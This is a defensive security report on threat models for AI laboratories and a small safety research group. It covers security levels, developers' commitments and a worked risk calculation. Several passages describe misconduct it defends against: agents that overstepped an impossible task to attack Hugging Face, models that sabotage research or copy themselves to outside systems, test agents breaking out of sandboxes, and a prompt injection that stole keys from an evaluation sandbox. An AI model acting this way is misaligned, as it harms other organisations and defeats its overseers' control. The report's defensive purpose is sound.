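The 2024 scheme has no class for a laboratory's own models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not fit any of its five classes. About 1,200 agents took part, more than the staff of an OC5 operation, and they found zero-days. But they worked for only days, had no budget of their own, and began with an insider's access to OpenAI's research network.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI laboratories, data centres and government. In its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect the defences against states to cover much of this threat, and the first draft contains no measures specific to it.

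Some defences against spies also work against AI agents. A physical limit on outgoing data, for example, slows an agent as much as a spy. Personnel measures transfer less well. Interviews with former employers can reveal something about an applicant, but a model has no former employers, and its good behaviour in tests may not predict what it does when 1,200 copies of it are given an impossible task. A laboratory therefore needs to treat its agents as a separate class of adversary, one that has insider access and strong hacking skills and can act against the laboratory without being bribed.

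For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. The respondents ranked the study of AI systems attacking their own hosts fifth for cost-effectiveness, but did not place it among their ten most important priorities. The paper appeared in July 2026, so they probably answered before the Hugging Face attack.

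### Whom the developers say they defend against

The three best-known American developers describe their security targets in different terms, which makes them hard to compare.

Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on what a model can do and states them as RAND security levels. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it recommends level 2 for models that reach its first threshold for dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 4 for models that can automate AI research to a certain degree, but adds that the whole field must adopt this level. DeepMind explains some of its choices, which the evaluation welcomes. In one passage, it argues against higher security because society could adapt to a leak and automated defences could limit the harm, so the "costs to innovation" are probably not justified.

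The evaluation also criticises DeepMind's wording. DeepMind promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, and explains that this refers to the levels' goals and principles, not their concrete measures. Readers can therefore tell which class of attacker DeepMind has in mind, but not whether it has, say, two independent layers of defence.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which has since been replaced, listed the kinds of attackers its security standard for more dangerous models was meant to stop. These were criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and most insiders, which corresponds roughly to RAND's OC3 category. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and insiders compromised by a state. It would therefore have covered an opportunistic scan by a Russian intelligence group, but not a state campaign designed for Anthropic.

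OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ties safeguards to a model's capability, with stricter requirements at "High" and "Critical", and describes security mainly through principles such as layered defence and restricted access. It does not adopt RAND's classes, so outsiders find it harder to tell which attackers OpenAI would accept being unable to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers commit to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

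If a laboratory does not plan to defend against certain adversaries, saying so explicitly is more useful than making a vague promise of security, because customers, governments and outside testers can then plan around the gap or object to it.

### How high to aim

Most people agree that an AI laboratory should be able to stop criminals. They disagree about whether it should also be able to stop the most capable state attackers, which would require it to work very differently.

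Thiergart and colleagues give the clearest picture of what SL5 would require. The whole research network would have no outside connection. The weights would sit in still more isolated enclaves, each in a single building, where only approved and signed code can run. Staff would carry large data transfers between enclaves by hand on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Staff would need vetting, and two people would have to be present in the most sensitive areas. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

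Protecting methods at the same level would intrude further on people's lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and bans on remote work. Many researchers would leave a company that imposed these measures, and some might take their knowledge to a less careful competitor. The experts broadly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense.

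Which adversaries a laboratory should plan for depends partly on whose losses count. In an invented example, a control costs £50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. A theft would cost the company £1 billion and everyone else £9 billion. The control saves the company an expected £20 million a year, which is less than it costs, but it saves the company and everyone else £200 million in total. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially, and their respondents ranked a national strategy to deter theft by states as the most important priority. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, goes further and proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

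A defence doesn't have to be perfect to be useful against a state. If it stops OC4 operations, the state has to use one of its few top-priority operations on the laboratory or choose another target. The money would therefore not necessarily be wasted even if no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, as some of the experts RAND interviewed believed. Others thought SL3 was enough against everybody.

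The technical obstacles have shrunk somewhat. In 2024 RAND said SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that developers could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology. These facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. They would not suit a laboratory whose researchers alter the model every day, though they could suit a government that needs an unchanging model in an emergency.

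A fairly small group of people produced much of this work. Sella Nevo co-wrote RAND's original study, its extension to methods and the list of priorities. Several of his co-authors on the list work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories. Gekker and colleagues disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check for this. Even so, because these publications share authors, they do not independently confirm one another.

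Cost is a stronger argument against imposing SL5 on everything now than against preparing for it. A company can strengthen its passwords in a week but needs years to construct a shielded building or influence the design of a chip. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Starting the slow projects early keeps that option open without making researchers work in isolation today.

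The cases support planning for OC3 attackers across all of a leading laboratory's assets, including keys, test systems and staff records, because individuals can now do much of what OC3 describes. Its weights and its unreleased models with strong hacking abilities justify defences against OC4 attackers. A small safety group has no reason to defend against OC5 attackers, and could not afford to. It can make itself a less attractive target by examining unreleased models on the developer's premises or systems, without keeping a copy or standing access.

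## How does a case become part of a threat model?

A published attack becomes useful to another organisation once it has worked out whether the same attack could happen there. The usual procedure is to break the case into the attacker's actions, match each action to an entry in a public catalogue, and determine which of them would work against the organisation's own systems. The organisation then estimates the likelihood and harm of the whole sequence, chooses a control to block it, and tests the control.

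Our example is an invented research group of 30 people that studies the safety of language models. It keeps its code and documents in cloud services, and its staff connect from home through one network appliance. Its most valuable assets are API keys for several developers' models, pre-release access to one developer's next model, and a set of unpublished evaluations. All figures about the group are invented to show the arithmetic and aren't meant for other organisations to use.

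### Breaking a case into steps

MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 already maps the campaign to ATT&CK techniques, so the group can start with the third step. The table lists six of these techniques.

| What Claude did for the attackers | ATT&CK technique | Would it work against the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned the target's systems for weaknesses | Active Scanning | Yes, anyone can scan the appliance |
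| Exploited a flaw in a public web server | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Not on the website, which an outside company runs, but possibly on the appliance |
| Took certificates from settings files | Credentials In Files | Yes, two researchers keep API keys in their project files |
| Logged in to internal systems with what it had found | Valid Accounts | Yes, the keys work from any address |
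| Searched databases for valuable information | Data from Information Repositories | Yes, the evaluations sit in a shared code repository |
| Created a hidden account | Create Account | Partly, since only three people can create accounts |

The case is relevant to the group even though the group has no web server with the flaw that Claude exploited. That flaw let the attackers in from the internet, and a flaw in the appliance could do the same. The table also shows that the group doesn't have to block every step. If the researchers move their keys out of the project files, an intruder who gets past the appliance has much less to steal and fewer places to go next.

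ATT&CK mainly describes attacks on ordinary computers and networks. Its companion catalogue, MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), describes attacks on AI systems. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers gaining access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning a model or training a substitute to test attacks on.

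Some cases need entries from both ATLAS and ATT&CK. GTG-50020 used planted instructions to steal keys from an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, and later used the keys. The planted instructions were a prompt injection, which ATLAS covers, and the use of the keys falls under Valid Accounts in ATT&CK.

ATLAS also labels each technique by how well the evidence supports it. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown it can work, "demonstrated" that testers have done it on a realistic system, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE rates collecting public models and datasets as realized, but reading a target's technical blog only as feasible. An attacker can easily read a blog, but doing so leaves little evidence for an investigator to find. The labels show only what people have documented, so the group still has to judge which attacks it is likely to face.

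### Estimating likelihood and harm

The group identifies four paths from the public cases and gives each a yearly probability and a loss.

| Path | Yearly probability | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen developer token | 0.10 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Injected evaluation sandbox | 0.05 | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| Deceived employee | 0.08 | $400,000 | $32,000 |
| Unpatched appliance | 0.04 | $300,000 | $12,000 |

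A path's probability is easier to estimate one step at a time. For the stolen token, the group thinks there is a 40% chance that someone accidentally publishes a token during the year, a 50% chance that an attacker finds it while it still works, and a 50% chance that it opens something valuable. Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the tokens expired sooner, the second figure might fall to 25%, which would halve the result to 0.05.

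To find the chance that at least one path succeeds, the group multiplies the chances that each one fails and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.96) ≈ 0.245.

The group therefore has roughly a one in four chance of a break-in during the year. Halving the probability of a stolen token from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces the total to about 0.203. Halving the probability of any other single path would reduce the total by less, because a stolen token is the most likely path.

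Halving the likelihood of the token path saves an expected $7,500 a year, but doing the same for the sandbox path saves $15,000. The sandbox loss is high because the developer would probably withdraw the group's pre-release access and the evaluations might become worthless. The group should still shorten its tokens' lifetime first, because that takes a day's work, while rebuilding the sandbox takes weeks.

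### Why the paths are not independent

The multiplication assumes that success on one path doesn't change the chance of success on the others, which is doubtful. An attacker who wants a pre-release model will try several paths, as GTG-50020 did. One success can also lead to another, for instance when a deceived employee's laptop contains a developer token. And if nobody at the group reads security alerts at the weekend, all four paths are more dangerous then.

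Suppose a capable attacker targets the group in one year out of five. In those years, each path is three times as likely to succeed as in the table, and in other years it is half as likely. The averages are still 0.10, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.04. But the chance of at least one break-in is about 60% in a targeted year and 13% in other years, which averages 22% instead of 24.5%. The chance that two or more paths succeed in the same year rises from 2.4% to 4.1%.

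Assuming independence therefore slightly overstates how often the group has a bad year and understates how bad the worst years are. A group with one part-time security person may be able to handle a stolen token, but could struggle if an attacker also got into the appliance that week.

### Is a group of thirty people worth attacking?

The point Grosse and colleagues make about attackers weighing gain against effort can be written as a rule, in which the attacker acts if

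p × V > c,

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attempt.

If the probability of success, p, is 0.02 and the value of the prize, V, is $50,000, the expected gain is $1,000. A manual campaign that costs $20,000 is not worth running against this group, because at those odds the prize would have to be worth more than $1 million. An automated campaign that costs $500 is worth running for any prize above $25,000, including this one.

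Small organisations used to benefit from this calculation. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only uniform automated scanning. Agents make it practical to study an obscure organisation's own applications, forgotten web addresses and old code. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which agents used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques to do work that would normally take human operators about two weeks.

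Lower costs also lead to more attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 14 independent attempts a year give about a 25% chance of at least one break-in, which is close to the group's estimate. Doubling the attempts to 28 raises the chance to 43%.

A defender can change each term in the rule. A spending limit on the group's keys reduces what a thief can gain from them. If the limit lowers V to $20,000, the expected gain is $400, less than the campaign's $500 cost. With V unchanged, halving p to 0.01 would reduce the expected gain to $500, so the attacker would only break even.

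The rule works less well for attackers who don't pay their own costs. According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, observed an ARTEX campaign in which attackers used stolen model keys to fund the search for more keys. When c is close to zero, almost any prize is worth an attempt. A spy's V is also hard to express in dollars. The group can expect spending limits to discourage thieves, but not a state that wants the group's unpublished evaluations.

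### Choosing a control for each path

Mandiant's guidance on intrusions by agents appeared on 30 October 2026 in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). A Japanese article about it, ITmedia's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, lists the main recommendations:

- restrict access to the interfaces that administrators use
- issue credentials that expire quickly and permit only what their holder needs
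- fix flaws and divide the network into separate parts
- limit how many messages business software can send
- watch for unusual logins, API use and data transfers.

The limit on messages comes from a case in which an intruder used a company's own notification system to email more than 1,300 employees. The group has no such system, so it can leave out that limit, but the other items fit its four paths.

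To limit the damage from a stolen developer token, the group replaces its permanent keys with ones that expire after a day, each restricted to one project and a small daily budget. Expiry alone would not be enough, because an attacker can use a key well before the day is over. In a case that Microsoft reported, an agent went from searching GitHub for secrets to taking data from a cloud store for passwords and keys in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Expiry does help with keys that people have forgotten. In a case connected with the security company Barracuda, an unused cloud key led to the compromise of about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours. For keys that are still valid, narrow permissions help by restricting what an attacker can do. ITmedia mentions ARTEX attacks that failed because the stolen account lacked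 the necessary rights.

The group assumes that a model in the evaluation sandbox will sometimes obey planted text, so it keeps anything valuable, including production keys, out of the sandbox. A small program outside the sandbox adds the key to each request, so the model never sees it. A model that obeys planted text could still send requests through this program, so the program also enforces a spending limit. Pre-release access goes through a separate system that never processes material from outsiders.

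An organisation whose threat model includes deceived employees needs to confirm any request for money, a password reset or access to a model through a second channel, such as a call to a number already in the staff directory. This would help against attackers who call the help desk posing as employees who need a new password, as in cases that Mandiant investigates. CISA also recommends login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key that works only on the genuine website. But a security key would not by itself stop the trick that GTG-20006 used, because its victims approved the attacker's login on a genuine Microsoft page.

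To avoid running an unpatched appliance, the group installs urgent fixes within a day instead of at the end of the month. It also blocks access to the appliance's administration page from the internet, which helps with flaws that have no fix yet. Roth goes further and wants a reason for keeping each service, plug-in and long-lived credential. For a group of 30, the best option may be to replace the appliance with a cloud service that its provider patches.

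Alerts on noisy scanning apply to all four paths. In one campaign against Microsoft 365 accounts, attackers using ARTEX produced more than 151,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute, far more than employees mistyping passwords would cause. Defenders can also plant honeytokens, false credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, as the NCSC advises in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Microsoft found that decoys both reduced attack traffic and gave accurate alerts, according to ITmedia's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*.

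An alert is useless if nobody has the authority to act on it. Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to switch off an important system takes an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that consulted more than 800 heads of security, also found that the hardest gaps were organisational, such as chains of approval. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA advises organisations to name in advance the people authorised to contain an attack. The group has nobody on duty at night, so it lets software cancel all of a project's keys as soon as someone touches a honeytoken, even though a false alarm would lose a researcher a morning's work.

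### An entry for the group's own agents

The group also runs agents, some to write code and some as the subjects of hacking tests. These agents need their own entry in the threat model because much of the harm would fall on other organisations. The adversary is an agent that oversteps its task. The path runs from the sandbox to the internet, perhaps through a service that supplies software packages, and then to another organisation's servers.

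An organisation can make a rough first estimate of likelihood from the public record. At Anthropic's rate of about one break-in per 23,500 test runs, a group that makes 2,000 similar runs in a year has about an 8% chance of at least one break-in that year. The true figure could be very different, because Anthropic's rate is based on only three incidents with related causes, and AISI recorded unauthorised actions in 8% of individual runs, though most were less serious than a break-in.

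If the group combined this 8% with its other four paths, the total would rise from 24.5% to about 31%. Keeping the entry separate is clearer because the losses include a victim's costs, a possible lawsuit and the trust of the developer that supplied the model.

The group runs its tests in a sandbox with no direct or indirect internet connection, checks that isolation before every test, and logs all attempted outbound traffic. It also publishes a contact address so that a victim can reach someone who can stop the agents. MITRE notes that AI agents commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts, so an intruder who takes over a coding agent may gain more than one who takes over its user's account. The group therefore limits each coding agent to one project and gives it no access to the evaluations.

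### Testing the controls

A control that exists only in a document may fail when someone needs it. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, describes two tests in which CISA's staff attacked organisations at their request. At one, they took over several workstations and moved to other systems without the security team noticing. At the other, the security team caught and isolated the first attempt. CISA's staff then continued from inside the network as if the break-in had succeeded, and the security team intercepted some of that activity too.

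The group can test most of its controls with little effort. For the token path, it publishes a honeytoken in one of its own repositories and measures how long the alert takes to arrive. It puts a worthless secret in the evaluation sandbox, along with a harmless instruction to reveal it, and checks whether the secret gets out. A colleague phones staff and asks for an unusual favour in the director's name. When the appliance's maker next publishes an urgent fix, someone records how many hours the group takes to install it. An authorised scan on a Sunday night tests both the alert and the response.

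Passing a test once proves fairly little. If all 30 employees correctly phone back to check a false request, the group's true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 30 would pass. Employees may also do better in the week after a training session than six months later. The group should repeat its tests and update the probabilities in its threat model when a control fails.

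### Where the probabilities come from

Researchers have tried to put such estimates on a firmer footing. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model estimates yearly damage from four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

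One study splits an attack's chance of success by ATT&CK step. It first estimates each factor without AI, using past cases and threat reports, and then estimates how that factor would change if an AI system could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

Nine security experts estimated each factor in one of the nine models using the Delphi method. They gave their estimates and their uncertainty, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and combined the values. This produced a range of possible damage, with a probability for each part of the range.

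In seven of the nine models, the estimated total risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas one expert's guess at the number of attackers can easily be ten times another's.

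Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts for the estimates in the other models. Compared with the human panel, these simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often lower quantities, and they were less uncertain. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values. Nobody has compared the estimates with what later happened, so agreement between the human and simulated experts does not show that either group is right. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

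The research group cannot use those numbers directly, because they describe the damage that all attackers of one kind do to all their victims, and the group needs the chance that someone breaks into one organisation. But it can copy the method. Suppose five employees separately estimate the yearly chance of a stolen token at 3%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 30%. The median is 10%, but before using it, the group should ask the person who said 30% for a reason, since that person may be the only one who remembers that there are old keys in a shared notebook.

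In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues developed the idea for AI companies' safety thresholds, which they criticise for relying on capability tests or narrow scenarios with little connection to evidence from real attacks. As an example, they break AI-assisted phishing into measurable variables.

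The earlier calculation with targeted and ordinary years is a very small Bayesian network, with one variable, whether a capable attacker has singled out the group, that affects all four paths. It shows how to use new evidence. Before anything happens, the chance of a targeted year is 20%. If the group discovers a stolen token, that chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.30) ÷ 0.10 = 60%.

The yearly chance that an employee is deceived then doubles from 8% to 16%, and the chances of the other two paths also double. So when a token is stolen, the group should warn its staff and check its sandbox as well as cancel the token. With the simple multiplication, the group would have learned nothing about the other paths from the theft.

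### Planning for more than the last famous case

A dramatic case can distort all of these estimates, because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily remember an example. After reading about GTG-50020, the group might spend its whole budget on the evaluation sandbox. Figures on ordinary intrusions can help correct this bias. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the cases where investigators could identify the entry method, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Voice phishing accounted for 11%, access left over from an earlier compromise for 10%, and email phishing for 6%.

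The group rated its appliance as the least likely path, although exploits are at the top of Mandiant's list. The group may have a good reason, since it has only one such device and many of Mandiant's clients have hundreds. But if it can't give a reason, the estimate of 0.04 is probably too low. The four paths don't include leftover access, so the group should also check whether anyone could still log in with a former employee's account.

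These figures can't be used as the group's probabilities. They give each method's share of known intrusions at organisations that hired Mandiant, not the chance of suffering an intrusion. They also cover 2025, before attackers adopted ARTEX. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributed the vast majority of intrusions to human and systemic failures. A group that relied only on such figures would have been late to notice the change in the autumn of 2026. Relying on older data is less risky than this suggests, however, because CISA found in its alert of 30 November that the new frameworks use the same techniques and target the same flaws as before, only faster and more widely.

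The alerts on noisy scanning depend on recent cases more than the group's other controls do. They suit today's noisy frameworks but would often miss a quiet intruder. Mandiant found that the median time between break-in and discovery in 2025 espionage cases was 122 days. Intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network appliances remained for about 400 days, according to ITmedia's *「90日間ログ保持」はもう古い VPNの脆弱性やActive Directoryを悪用するランサムウェアの実態と対策* (2026). An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days, as many do, could not find out how such an intruder got in.

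ITmedia also reports an estimate that attackers exploited flaws, on average, seven days before a patch appeared. That average includes zero-days, so prompt patching can still help, but the group can't rely on it to stop attackers getting in through its appliances. Keeping login records for two years would cost a group of 30 very little, and would help its investigators whether the intruder was an AI agent, a spy or a former colleague.
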